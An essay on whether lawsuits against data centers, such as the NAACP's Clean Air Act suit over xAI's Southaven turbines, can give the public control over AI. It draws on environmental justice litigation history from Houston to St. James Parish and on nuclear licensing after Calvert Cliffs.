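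If a data center ran on unpermitted gas turbines and did nothing but forecast the weather, its neighbors could sue under section 304 of the Clean Air Act, and a judge could shut the turbines off. The strength of a pollution suit therefore depends on the power supply, not on how dangerous the AI is. A successful suit makes the site cleaner, and the same law gives neighbors no claim against a clean site.

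Governments can restrict AI models directly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models because of their cybersecurity capabilities, as the blogger Andy Masley mentions in an essay on data centers and AI safety. A data center's neighbors could not have sought that order in a Clean Air Act suit.

These limits are a problem for people who present the suits as a form of public control over AI, but not for residents who only want cleaner air. One reply, in Dave Karpf's *The data center bankshot*, compares data center fights to the use of copyright law against deepfake pornography. A victim who reports a copyright violation is much more likely to get the image taken down than one who reports abuse, so people use copyright law. But a copyright complaint removes the image the victim objects to, whereas a pollution order leaves the AI model in place. A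 long shutdown in Southaven would interrupt Grok only until xAI found lawful power, and it would interrupt harmless uses along with harmful ones.

### Lawsuits and social movements

Scholars argued over what lawsuits can do for a cause long before AI, mostly with civil rights cases in mind. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg concluded in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that American courts rarely produce major social change on their own, because judges need a legal basis for their orders, seldom defy the other branches of government for long, and depend on others to carry out their rulings.

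Rosenberg's main example is school segregation, which the Supreme Court declared unconstitutional in 1954. Ten years later, by his figures, only about 1% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. By 1972–73 the share was 91%. In between, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and federal officials began threatening to cut off funding to segregated districts. Rosenberg compared courts to flypaper because they attract reformers who might achieve more through politics.

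By Rosenberg's reasoning, the Southaven suit has a fair chance against the turbines. Congress has already passed the statute the suit relies on, and xAI can comply by buying equipment, although the executive branch sides with the company. A suit to control what xAI trains would have no such statute to rely on.

Derrick Bell, who had supervised desegregation cases for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, argued in "Serving Two Masters" (1976) that civil rights lawyers and their donors kept pressing for racially balanced schools after many Black parents had come to care more about the quality of teaching. In Atlanta, the local NAACP branch accepted less integration in return for more Black control of the school administration, and the national organization opposed the deal.

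A campaign that used pollution suits to slow AI down would risk the same conflict. If a company offered filters, air monitors and money for a clinic, the neighbors might be delighted, but allies who had joined to slow the company's AI would get nothing.

Luke Cole, a lawyer who worked with farmworker communities in California, applied this criticism to pollution cases in a 1992 article on what he called environmental poverty law. He thought companies put hazardous plants in poor places because the residents lacked political power, so a lawsuit treated only a symptom. Many of the hazards were also legal. Worse, a suit moved the struggle to a forum that favored companies, where expensive lawyers and experts counted for more than a crowd and residents watched other people speak for them. Cole advised lawyers to ask whether a tactic would educate people, build the movement and address the cause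 of the problem. He still went to court for his clients, but he wanted the case to support their organizing.

Southaven partly fits Cole's description. Much of the case has been about whether a turbine on a trailer counts as "mobile", and a nurse who can't sleep because of the noise has no special authority on that question. But his advice assumes that organizing has some chance of working, and a packed hearing did not stop Mississippi from permitting xAI's permanent plant.

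The best-known reply to the skeptics is Michael McCann's *Rights at Work* (1994), a study of the American pay equity campaign. Unions and women's groups wanted employers to pay the same for jobs of comparable value, whether mostly women or mostly men did them. In a leading case, a federal judge ruled against the state of Washington in 1983, and an appeals court reversed him in 1985, but the state then agreed to raise pay in the disputed jobs. McCann found that the suits brought press attention, helped unions recruit and gave them something to bargain with, even though the courts turned against the legal theory. In a review of the book, Rosenberg questioned whether McCann had shown that the lawsuits caused these gains. The unions were organizing at the same time.

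Imperial County offers some support for McCann. Opponents of the data center there sued, demanded a moratorium and collected signatures to recall two supervisors within a few months, so the lawsuit evidently didn't keep people from organizing. But the unions McCann studied wanted higher pay and sued over pay, whereas a movement that grows out of pollution suits may care mainly about pollution.

### Whether AI safety advocates should join in

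People who want limits on AI itself have mostly looked to national law. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to ban the construction of new data centers until Congress passes broader AI legislation. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) opens its findings with experts' warnings of "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. The ban would end only when Congress had acted on AI, whereas an injunction against unpermitted turbines ends when the company gets its permit, regardless of what AI it is training. The ban would therefore give AI safety advocates bargaining power that a pollution suit can't.

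The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports that more than 200 environmental groups have called for a national moratorium too, and that three Indigenous groups want a three-year moratorium on tribal lands. The North Carolina Environmental Justice Network and its partners have helped pass at least 17 local moratoriums, according to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026).

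AI safety advocates worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping human control. They disagree about whether to join the movement against data centers, and those in favor point first to its larger turnout. The largest AI safety protest in US history, held in San Francisco in March 2026, drew 200 people, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Six months earlier, hundreds had come to a planning meeting about one proposed data center in Howell Township, Michigan, a township of about 8,000 people. More than a hundred spoke against the project, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m.

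However, almost two thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water. *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026) reports on a randomized trial in which the research group Social Change Lab tested 11 arguments about AI's harms with 3,467 people. Environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, and the risk of human extinction came last. The trial measured willingness, which may differ from what people go on to do. If the result holds, environmental arguments are the most likely to draw people to meetings, but those people will not have come to talk about extinction.

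In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Shakeel Hashim calls safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition. He cites the analyst Anton Leicht, who expects environmental and labor groups to prevail whenever interests conflict, because their lobbies and constituencies are bigger. Hashim also criticizes the Sanders bill for never defining "safe". Even so, he thinks populism may be the only way for worries about extinction to be heard, since he thinks Washington is unlikely to pass strong technical rules.

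The strains are already visible. Faiz Shakir, a Sanders adviser, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development". In a North Carolina primary, a political action committee led by a prominent safety advocate backed the incumbent against a challenger Sanders had endorsed. On the right, Humans First's *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked* attacks secret data center deals but rejects a national moratorium.

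Masley worries that a moratorium on new data centers could crowd out better laws. Voters may see a ban on buildings as the toughest position on AI, so a politician who backs one gets the credit and the next proposal to regulate models looks unnecessary. He also argues that limits on new data centers mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users and have little effect on training the most powerful models. Separately, blocked projects may move elsewhere. He thinks a national moratorium combined with strict export controls might be good policy, however.

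*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also warns that if voters come to see AI safety as left-wing environmentalism, conservatives will find it easier to oppose serious rules later. The post instead favors working toward a verified treaty that bans superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

A later post on the same forum, *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, recommends joining in and asking for something in return. Its author, who does not think a moratorium is good policy, suggests asking a county commissioner to slip a clause against "untested models" into a data center ban. The clause might not survive in court, since a county has little obvious authority over what AI companies release. The author doesn't mind, because a legal fight would make people think about what an untested model is. This resembles the tactics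 McCann describes.

Karpf hopes for more. He thinks AI companies depend on investors who believe that the technology is arriving fast. In his account, local opposition slows construction, investors lose that belief, and the investment bubble bursts. The public then has more say over AI because the companies have less power. This argument depends on the premise that hype sustains the companies. Anthropic's spending of $1.25 billion a month on SpaceX's computing suggests that developers badly want the compute itself, in which case local opposition may only make compute more expensive.

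Karpf may still be right that opposition frightens the industry. Masley infers from the companies' modest spending against the backlash that they are not very worried, but VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* in August that AI chief executives were in "full panic mode". Their report covered the political backlash as a whole, so it shows little about how much the companies fear lawsuits.

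People on the left who want more public control over AI also disagree about whether blocking data centers helps to achieve it. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking them a tempting shortcut and argues that moratoriums would probably concentrate wealth further. A Guardian opinion piece, *The fight against AI datacenters isn’t just about tech* (2026), replies to such critics by defending the local fights as a way for ordinary people to get a say in fundamental decisions.

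Masley's other objection is that much of the backlash rests on false claims, especially about water. He thinks safety advocates who repeat them will lose the trust they need for their own unusual warnings. He also says that most communities would accept data centers if they knew all the drawbacks and benefits. That is harder to reconcile with Southaven, where satellites have measured the pollution.

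A pollution suit has an advantage over a petition or a protest on this point, because the plaintiffs have to prove what they allege and the company's lawyers have every reason to find errors. A safety advocate who shares Masley's scruples about doubtful statistics could support the NAACP's case without repeating one.

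## How environmental justice campaigns changed earlier industrial projects

Residents of poor and minority neighborhoods were suing over landfills, incinerators and chemical plants decades before anyone sued over a data center. The outcomes of those projects are some of the best evidence of how much leverage a community gains by suing. Most of the residents lost on the claim they cared about most, that officials had picked their neighborhood because of race. Several groups stopped the project anyway, though some of the companies then built elsewhere.

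### Houston and Warren County

In October 1979, residents of a mostly minority area of Houston sued to revoke a state permit for a garbage landfill. The site was 1,700 feet from a mostly Black high school that had no air conditioning. Their lawyer, Linda McKeever Bullard, argued that the Texas Department of Health had discriminated by race. The suit is generally considered the first in the United States to make that argument against a waste site.

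Her husband, the sociologist Robert Bullard, collected data for the case. He counted 17 landfills and incinerators that had served Houston since the 1920s and found that 14 were in Black neighborhoods, although only about a quarter of residents were Black.

Judge Gabrielle McDonald of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to stop the landfill in *Bean v. Southwestern Waste Management Corp* (1979). She agreed that it threatened irreparable harm. But the Supreme Court had held a few years earlier that plaintiffs in such cases must prove that officials intended to discriminate, and she didn't think the figures proved intent. The defendants had their own list of the 17 sites operating with health department permits in 1978, and 14 of those had opened in census tracts where minorities made up half the population or less.

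The two counts support opposite conclusions partly because Bullard looked at neighborhoods and the defendants at census tracts, which can be large. McDonald noticed that one site in a mostly white tract was next to a Black community called Riceville, and she wrote that the outcome would be quite different if most of the others were like it. She also wanted to know how large an area a landfill affects. Satellite data can now show how large an area air pollution affects, as it has at Southaven. Better maps might have helped the Houston residents, because McDonald accepted that a stark enough pattern could prove intent by itself.

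She also wrote that she would have refused the permit if she had been the permitting official, and called the decision to grant it "unfortunate and insensitive". The landfill opened. According to Robert Bullard's *Dumping in Dixie* (1990), the city council then barred city garbage trucks from using it and restricted new waste sites near schools, and the state began asking landfill applicants for data on the surrounding population.

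The campaign in Warren County, North Carolina, also failed to stop a landfill. In 1978, waste haulers dumped oil containing PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment, along more than 200 miles of the state's roads. The state decided to bury the contaminated soil in Warren County, which was poor and mostly Black. The county sued and lost. In 1982, the NAACP asked a federal judge to block the landfill as racially discriminatory, and he refused. When the trucks arrived that September, protesters lay down in the road, and police made more than 500 arrests over several weeks, but the state still filled the landfill.

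The governor promised the protesters that the state would put no more landfills in the county and would clean up this one when the technology allowed. The state finished the cleanup in 2003, at a cost of about $18 million. Walter Fauntroy, the District of Columbia's delegate to Congress, was among those arrested, and he asked the General Accounting Office to study where hazardous waste landfills were. The office reported in 1983 that three of the four such landfills in eight southeastern states were in mostly Black communities. *Shintech* (Houck, 2019), a history of the movement in Louisiana, cites that study and a 1987 national study by the United Church of Christ as the documentary basis for activists' claims. In 1994 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to address environmental justice in their work, but his order gave nobody a right to sue.

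### Kettleman City and the missing translation

Chemical Waste Management runs a hazardous waste landfill about three miles from Kettleman City, a small farm town in California. The town is over 98% Latino, according to Altshuler Berzon (2023), a law firm that wrote a memo on the site for state regulators. Around 1990 the company proposed adding an incinerator that could burn hundreds of millions of pounds of toxic waste a year. Kings County prepared an environmental review, as CEQA requires, but did not translate it, although about 40% of local residents were Latinos with limited English. At the public hearing, officials told Spanish speakers to go to the back of the room, according to Greenaction (2021), a group that campaigned against the incinerator.

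The residents sued with the help of Luke Cole, the lawyer who warned his colleagues that lawsuits could drain a movement. They made a federal civil rights claim that the company had targeted the town because its people were poor and Latino. *Civil Rights, Environmental Rights* (Jensen, 2013) describes the claim as the first of its kind. But their state suit over the quality of the county's review mattered more. On December 30, 1991, a California judge ruled the review inadequate (*El Pueblo Para el Aire y Agua Limpio v. County of Kings*, 1992, summarized in Environmental Law Reporter). He faulted its reasoning about air quality and held that the lack of Spanish translation had "effectively precluded" the residents' meaningful involvement (reprinted in *Public Participation Requirements and Language Access*, Race, Racism and the Law).

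The residents only had to show that the county had not done what the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) required, not that anyone at the county disliked Latinos. A hearing that many neighbors couldn't follow was evidence that the county had not met those requirements.

As with the Imperial County data center, the ruling left officials free to approve the project after a better study, but the company withdrew the proposal in 1993, before they had done so. Greenaction credits the united opposition of the town and its allies. The ruling gave opponents almost two more years to campaign, so the court and the campaign probably both contributed.

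The landfill stayed, and officials later let it expand. In 2009, Greenaction and residents surveyed the town and reported many birth defects. State health officials investigated and found no common cause. In 2016, a quarter century after the ruling on translation, the residents' group settled a civil rights dispute with the state's environmental agencies. The agencies agreed to support asthma programs, monitor air and water, and provide information in Spanish (YubaNet, 2016).

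### How the civil rights route narrowed

Courts have read the ban on racial discrimination in section 601 of Title VI as covering only intentional discrimination. Section 602 requires federal agencies to write rules that carry out the ban, and the EPA's 1984 rules also forbid decisions with a discriminatory effect, whatever the intent. Because state environmental agencies take EPA money, lawyers hoped residents could sue them under these rules and win with the kind of statistics that had failed in Houston.

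In 1996, residents of Chester, Pennsylvania, a mostly Black city near Philadelphia, sued the state's environmental agency over a permit for a plant that would treat contaminated soil. They alleged that since 1987 the agency had approved waste facilities in Chester with a total capacity of 2.1 million tons a year, compared with 1,400 tons in the rest of the county. In December 1997, a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, let their disparate impact claim go ahead.

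The ruling alarmed business lawyers. In *A Race-Based Waste Case*, Yamada urged the Supreme Court to reverse it, arguing that it would let people use civil rights law to challenge land use decisions and private businesses that they could not challenge under any other law. The Court agreed to hear the case. The company then withdrew its permit application, according to Riker Danzig's *Environmental Justice Enduring Roller Coaster Rulings*. In August 1998 the Court dismissed the case as moot at the residents' request, according to *Supreme Court Dismissal of Environmental Justice Case*, a memo by the EPA's acting general counsel (Fulton, 1998).

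The residents of Chester got what they wanted, since nobody would build the soil plant. But the Court also vacated the Third Circuit's decision, so other communities could no longer rely on it. Those communities may not have lost much, because the justices had already agreed to hear the case, and three years later a majority of them rejected the same legal theory.

*Alexander v. Sandoval* was a dispute over Alabama's practice of giving its driver's license exam only in English. On April 24, 2001, the Supreme Court held five to four that private people could sue under Title VI for intentional discrimination but not to enforce federal agencies' disparate impact rules.

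Five days earlier, residents of Camden, New Jersey, had won under those rules. The St. Lawrence Cement Company had built a $50 million plant in Waterfront South, a mostly Black and Hispanic neighborhood that already had many contaminated sites and industrial facilities, as Gibbons' *Third Circuit Closes Second Door on Plaintiffs* (2002) describes. The state had checked only that the plant's dust emissions would meet the national air standard. Judge Stephen Orlofsky ruled that the EPA's civil rights rules also required the state to consider the existing pollution and who lived with it. He barred the plant from operating.

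After *Sandoval*, Orlofsky kept his order in place by relying instead on a Reconstruction-era statute that lets people sue state officials for violating federal rights. The Third Circuit lifted the order on June 15, as the law professor Jeffrey Gaba notes, so the injunction lasted eight weeks. In December the court reversed him, with one judge dissenting, in *South Camden Citizens in Action v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (2001). The residents kept trying to prove intentional discrimination, and the docket that Butler (2022) summarizes runs to 2006, but the cement plant opened.

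The Washington Legal Foundation (2001), which had filed a brief against the residents, thought the decision might be a "death knell" for such suits. It objected that a judge had shut a factory without evidence that anyone meant to discriminate. The objection has some force from the company's side, because St. Lawrence had met the emission limits and had no obvious way to know what more the state should have required. But the rule against discriminatory effects was 17 years old by then, and New Jersey had accepted it when it took EPA money.

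The Camden case was an important loss for the movement because the plant had its permits and met its limits, so residents could not challenge it with a citizen suit. Disparate impact was the only federal claim that could have applied to a lawful plant in an overburdened neighborhood, and after 2001 only the government could bring it.

Residents can still file complaints asking the EPA to enforce its rules. Houck describes the agency as reluctant to act on such complaints, and the federal government has since withdrawn further from this kind of civil rights enforcement.

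### Shintech

Louisiana has had more of these disputes than most states. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), people live beside roughly 200 fossil fuel and petrochemical operations along about 85 miles of the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans. Activists call the area Cancer Alley.

Two earlier campaigns in Louisiana gave opponents of industrial projects practice. In 1989 a group of investors announced a $750 million nuclear fuel plant near Homer, a poor Black community in the north. Residents found national lawyers and contested the federal license for years, until the investors gave up, blaming "hellacious delays". The investors later built their plant in New Mexico. In Carville, south of Baton Rouge, residents fought a hazardous waste facility in 1993. When the clinic's lawyer asked where else the company had considered building, its witness couldn't give an exact location.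 Louisiana law requires the state to consider alternatives, so the state refused the permit, and an appeals court upheld the refusal. But the state rejected the residents' claim of racial discrimination.

In July 1996, people in Convent, a small community in St. James Parish (a parish is Louisiana's version of a county), learned that Shintech, a Japanese-owned company, wanted to build a $700 million PVC plastic plant there. Governor Mike Foster had promised the company a quick result six months earlier. Of the roughly 3,000 people nearby, 84% were Black. Their median income was $11,476, about half that of the parish, according to *Denying Access to Legal Representation* (Kuehn, 2000). Kuehn directed the law clinic that later represented them.

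Factories around Convent already released about 251,000 pounds of toxic air pollutants per square mile each year, 658 times the national average. Shintech planned to add almost 3 million pounds of air pollution a year, nearly 700,000 of it toxic. It would employ 165 people, and the state offered it more than $120 million in tax exemptions. State and industry officials conceded that few of the jobs would go to local people.

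The Christian Science Monitor's *Race, Jobs, Pollution In Bayou* reported in January 1998 that some residents saw the plant only as an unfair burden, while others welcomed the prospect of jobs paying $45,000. Black and white neighbors who opposed the plant formed the St. James Citizens for Jobs and the Environment. State officials treated them as adversaries. At the first permit hearing, officials let the company and its supporters speak first and kept the hearing going until 1 a.m. The governor's economic development chief had state lawyers look into the tax status of a group that had criticized the company's tax breaks.

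The residents had trouble finding a lawyer. National organizations turned them down. Kuehn, whose clinic at Tulane University in New Orleans was already overbooked, tried to avoid the case before agreeing to take it. His students then challenged the state's air, water and coastal permits, contested refusals to release public records, and petitioned the EPA to reject the air permits.

In September 1997 the EPA did so. Its regional office said it had no authority over the discrimination claims but found serious errors under the Clean Air Act, and Shintech had to go back to the state for new permits. The clinic had also filed a Title VI complaint with the EPA's civil rights office. The agency's head, Carol Browner, said she would speed up the review of that complaint if the new permit process did not address the residents' concerns. Because this was a complaint to an agency, not a lawsuit, *Sandoval*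 would not have blocked it.

More than a hundred residents came to the final hearing on Shintech's proposed plant in Convent in January 1998, and none spoke in favor of it. Around September 1, a state judge supported their demand for a hearing on whether the regulators were biased. Gray (1998), in *Shintech leaving St. James, heading to Plaquemine*, reported that Shintech suspended its plans for Convent later that month and instead proposed a $250 million plant upriver, next to a Dow Chemical factory.

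The dispute over Convent's air never reached a trial, and the EPA had not ruled on the civil rights complaint when Shintech left. The residents might well have lost that complaint. The following month, the EPA dismissed a comparable one about a steel mill planned for Flint, Michigan, reasoning that a plant within the national air standard had no adverse effect. The threat of a ruling, the delay and the bad publicity together seem to have helped Convent more than a ruling would have. Shintech also had a commercial reason to move, because buying a key ingredient from Dow would save it the cost of making its own.

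### What moving the plant achieved

The new site was in Addis, about 25 miles north of Convent. Addis residents were better off and nobody there raised environmental justice as an issue, according to Site Selection (2005), a trade magazine. The smaller plant was also cleaner. At Convent, Shintech would have made its own vinyl chloride, a carcinogen, but at Addis it would buy the chemical from Dow. Reports at the time put emissions at a third of those in the original plan, and Dow promised to offset the rest with its own cuts. Houck considers this outcome at least better for both industry and the environment, although the published figures covered only volatile organic compounds and included no such offset for other toxins.

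Pat Melancon, who led the Convent group, said the protests would continue until Shintech left Louisiana, but the company stayed. In 2005 it announced a much bigger complex at Plaquemine, about five miles from Addis, over environmentalists' objections. By 2015 its Louisiana plants were making vinyl chloride as well as PVC, and it was planning a $1.4 billion expansion that would bring its total investment in the state to $4.7 billion, according to Area Development's *Japan-Based Shintech Inc. Invests $1.4 Billion On Ethane Cracker Plant* (2015). Louisiana Economic Development's *Shintech Louisiana Announces $3.4 Billion Expansion* describes a further expansion that will add more vinyl chloride production, with the first phase due in 2030.

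A few years later, Shintech did build the part of the process that Convent had most reason to fear, but a short drive upriver, near Plaquemine. People there, rather than Convent's residents, had to live near it. Nobody can say how much Shintech would have built at Convent, but it added billions of dollars of plant at Plaquemine and might have done the same at Convent.

### The campaign against the law clinic

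Governor Foster called the clinic's students "outlaws" and "vigilantes", threatened Tulane's tax exemptions, and urged its graduates to stop donating. In May 1997 he also discussed what to do about the clinic with a council of New Orleans chief executives. Business groups then asked the Louisiana Supreme Court, which sets the rules for law students who practice in court, to restrict the clinic. The power utility Entergy, one of the companies involved, owned the Convent site and expected to sell Shintech $70 million of electricity a year.

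The court had turned down a similar request in 1993. This time the chief justice, Pascal Calogero, faced an election, and business money had helped unseat two of his colleagues. In June 1998 business leaders circulated a letter supporting him, and within days the court issued new restrictions. Student lawyers could no longer represent groups affiliated with national organizations. They could represent individuals and local groups only if those clients met the federal poverty line, which excluded many working people in places like Convent.

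The restrictions did not save the plant, and Shintech left three months later. In March 1999, after Calogero won his election, the court loosened them by doubling the income limit and dropping the ban on groups with national ties. Justice Bernadette Johnson dissented even from the milder version, pointing out that a review of every clinic in the state had found no violations of the old rules. A federal court acknowledged that political pressure led to the restrictions but upheld them.

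Houck thinks the business groups mostly failed, because the clinic's staff attorneys could still represent anyone they liked. Kuehn, who spent two years defending the clinic and then left Tulane, considers the episode a serious denial of access to lawyers. They can both be right, because the small clinic survived but spent much of that time defending itself.

Pressure on Tulane's clinic has continued. In 2010 Louisiana legislators rejected a bill aimed at it, and more recently a scientist on its staff resigned over what she called a gag order. Floodlight's *Tulane scientist resigns, citing 'gag order' on environmental justice research* quotes university emails in which administrators worry that Tulane could lose political support for a $600 million redevelopment project because of the clinic's work. Communities near data centers may face similar pressure on their lawyers. The Southaven plaintiffs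 have independent law firms, which are harder to pressure than a university clinic, but in a state with few public interest lawyers, an opponent that can remove the other side's counsel doesn't need to win the case.

### St. James Parish after Shintech

Driving Shintech out of Convent did not keep heavy industry out of the rest of St. James Parish. In 2014 the parish adopted a land use plan with a category called "Residential/Future Industrial", which it applied almost entirely to a mostly Black area. Under the plan, officials were to consider buffer zones around churches, but the map for this showed only Catholic churches, according to Houck.

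In 2018 the Taiwanese company Formosa chose the parish for a $9.4 billion plastics complex, less than a mile from part of Convent. The parish had by then dropped the unusual category, so Formosa needed special approval. The parish council granted it in January 2019, after a hearing at which the only speaker in favor worked for the company. Supporters elsewhere in the parish cited the promise of about 1,200 permanent jobs.

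The state issued the air permits in January 2020. RISE St. James, a local group, and several environmental organizations sued, arguing that the plant would push air pollution over national limits and that the state had not fairly weighed the plant's costs against its benefits (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Rise St. James v. Louisiana Department of Environmental Quality*). They relied partly on the legal duty that had blocked the Carville waste plant 30 years before, which requires the state to minimize environmental harm as far as the public welfare allows. Judge Trudy White of Louisiana's 19th Judicial District Court ruled for them in September 2022. An appeals court reversed her ruling in January 2024, and the groups went to the state's supreme court, according to a filing by Earthjustice (2024), which represented them. The appeals court found that the state had met its duty to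 minimize harm.

Despite that loss, the opponents had gained time through a federal review. Formosa needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to build in wetlands, and the Corps decided to carry out a full environmental review, which it expected to take more than two years, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Louisiana Plastics Plant Faces 2+ Year Delay For Environmental Review*. The complex was still a proposal when advocates later asked the state not to renew its air permits, according to Floodlight's *Regulators asked to deny permits for giant Louisiana plastics plant*.

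In 2023, RISE St. James, Inclusive Louisiana and a church sued the parish itself, accusing it of steering polluting plants into majority-Black districts for decades. They said 20 of the parish's 24 industrial sites were in such areas, according to Environmental Health News' *Federal court allows discrimination lawsuit against Louisiana petrochemical expansion to proceed*. They want a moratorium on new and expanded petrochemical plants there.

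A federal judge dismissed most of the case as too late, reasoning that the residents should have challenged the 2014 plan sooner. On April 9, 2025, the Fifth Circuit appeals court unanimously reversed that ruling, holding that the residents had standing to sue and had alleged continuing discrimination that went beyond one plan. The residents' lawyers announced the decision in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Landmark Environmental Racism Case Win* (2025). The parish asked the Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that the residents could not trace their injuries to anything the parish had done, but the Court declined in October, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Upholds Decision Reviving ‘Cancer Alley’ Lawsuit* (2025) reports.

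The ruling only lets the case begin, so calling it a landmark is generous. The residents still have to prove intent, as the Houston plaintiffs had to in 1979. They have better evidence, including a zoning category that set aside a Black district for future industry. They can also demand the parish's documents, whereas the Houston hearing came so soon after the complaint that McDonald said neither side had time to gather much evidence. If they win, the remedy would cover a whole class of future plants, which no court granted in the earlier cases.

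### Courts, organizing and relocation

No court in these disputes has given residents a lasting order based on racial discrimination by officials. The closest was Camden's eight-week injunction. The lasting legal victories came from ordinary rules about permits and studies. Kings County's review was inadequate, the Carville company hadn't looked at other sites, and Shintech's air permits had errors. This is encouraging for the NAACP in Southaven, where the claim is about missing permits.

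The effect of organizing is harder to judge, because the same people were usually organizing and suing. In Convent, residents packed hearings while their lawyers filed petitions, and a company deciding whether to stay would have noticed both. Houston and Warren County are clearer tests of organizing, since the plaintiffs lost there and the landfills opened. Political pressure later led to new siting rules, a cleanup and a national movement, but most of the benefit went to people elsewhere or came two decades later.

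Homer and Convent kept out plants that the companies then built elsewhere. Whether that made the world fairer depends on details the lawsuits did not control. Shintech moved to a richer community with a cleaner design, then expanded for 25 years. Opponents seem to have stopped the Chester soil plant and the Kettleman incinerator outright, perhaps because a waste company has less reason to build a new burner or treatment plant if nearby communities will fight it. These are the famous cases, and they leave out the many communities that never found a lawyer.

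The outcomes track the timing of each challenge more closely than the strength of its legal claim. In Kettleman City, Carville and Convent, the company still needed an approval before it could build, so each month of argument delayed the company and placed little burden on the residents. In Houston, the landfill was nearly finished when McDonald heard the case, and in Camden, the cement plant was ready to run. xAI's first turbines in Southaven were running before the NAACP sued, so the plaintiffs are in a similar position on timing to those in Camden, but they have a statute that does not require proof of motive.

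## What lawsuits changed across whole industries

Residents of Convent kept Shintech out, but the company went on building plastics plants elsewhere in Louisiana. Neighbors can block a plant at one site without changing the industry much. A few lawsuits have had wider effects, most clearly in nuclear power, and researchers have tried to measure those effects.

### Nuclear power after Calvert Cliffs

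In the late 1960s, a Maryland utility began building two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay. Local opponents worried about the warm water the plant would discharge into the bay. NEPA, the federal environmental review law, seemed to help them when it took effect in January 1970. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and licensed reactors, had to apply the law to them.

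The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote rules that postponed its new duty under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Nobody could raise environmental issues other than radiation in a licensing case that had formally begun before March 4, 1971, 14 months after NEPA took effect (Environmental Law Reporter, 1971). The commission said it needed an orderly transition and that the country urgently needed the electricity.

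The opponents sued over these rules rather than the plant itself, and won in July 1971. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit required the AEC to weigh environmental costs itself at every stage of licensing, whether or not anyone raised them. The judges wrote that the commission's narrow reading "makes a mockery of the Act".

The ruling affected every reactor in the country because a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), licensed them all. In October the chairman of the Federal Power Commission warned the AEC that reactors not yet running were supposed to supply 16% of the nation's spare generating capacity for the following summer, and more than 40% in several regions, according to the magazine Resources. The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told utility executives that the old ways of doing business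 were over, and the AEC began full environmental reviews.

Annual figures show a dip in licensing, though accounts of the episode often describe a freeze of about a year and a half. In the sample of 116 reactors in Cohen's *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), the AEC issued 8 construction permits in 1970, 4 in 1971, 9 in 1972 and 11 in 1973. Utilities do not seem to have lost interest, as they filed 5 applications in 1972, 19 in 1973 and 18 in 1974.

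The most influential lawsuit in the nuclear industry's history did not stop the plant its plaintiffs lived near. The two reactors at Calvert Cliffs opened in 1975 and 1977 and are still running.

### How much of nuclear power's decline came from lawsuits

Orders for nuclear plants collapsed a few years later, and some people blame the courts. The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* reports that activists legally challenged 73% of the license applications filed between 1970 and 1972, and it accuses them of using the legal process to harass the industry. Cohen's figures also show that challenges became normal. In 1968, 8 of 20 construction permit cases had no outside party taking part, but from 1971 to 1974 every case had at least one.

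Cohen also estimated that some kinds of intervention caused long delays, which added up to 10% to the cost of a plant. The longest delays came when opponents disputed the government's rules on how reactors should perform in an emergency, an issue that the licensing boards consistently refused to consider in individual cases. She found no sign that opponents could force major changes to a plant's design this way. Delays from environmental objections may have been shrinking by the end of the period she studied, as the commission learned to deal with them.

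A 10% premium is small compared with the rise in reactor prices. A large reactor cost $150 million to $200 million in the early 1970s and about $3 billion by the 1980s, before adjusting for inflation. But Cohen's sample stops at applications from 1974, so it can't show how much opponents added to the cost of later plants.

Intervention was also expensive for opponents. Cohen reports that fully challenging a construction permit cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, unadjusted for inflation. One North Carolina group without a lawyer agreed to an expedited hearing and only later learned that it had given up the right to present disputed evidence, so it could not use any of the journal articles on radiation it had collected.

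The best evidence on why utilities gave up is the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). By the end of 1982 utilities had canceled 100 reactors, or 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. The agency collected the reasons that utilities gave, and many gave more than one:

| Reason | Reactors affected |
|---|---|
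| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | about half |
| Trouble raising money | 44 |
| Changing rules, licensing delays and uncertainty | 37 |
| Other sources of power had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused to certify the plant | 6 |

No utility said that regulation alone had made it cancel. Lawsuits can explain only part of the 37, since that line also includes new safety rules, such as those that followed the Three Mile Island accident. But delay makes a plant harder to finance and easier for coal to undercut, so the lines about money and competition may include some of the harm done by lawsuits.

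Utilities also had a motive to blame regulators for abandoned plants. State commissions decided whether customers would pay for these plants, and they allowed only costs that managers had incurred prudently. A utility that blamed regulators looked more prudent than one that had misjudged demand. If anything, this makes it more striking that so many admitted to misjudging it.

France is the usual counterexample, but comparing it with the United States can't separate the effect of lawsuits from the effect of money. French courts and the country's centralized bureaucracy gave opponents few openings, and France kept building reactors while American utilities canceled theirs. The French national utility also belonged to the state, so it did not have to persuade nervous investors or a local rate commission.

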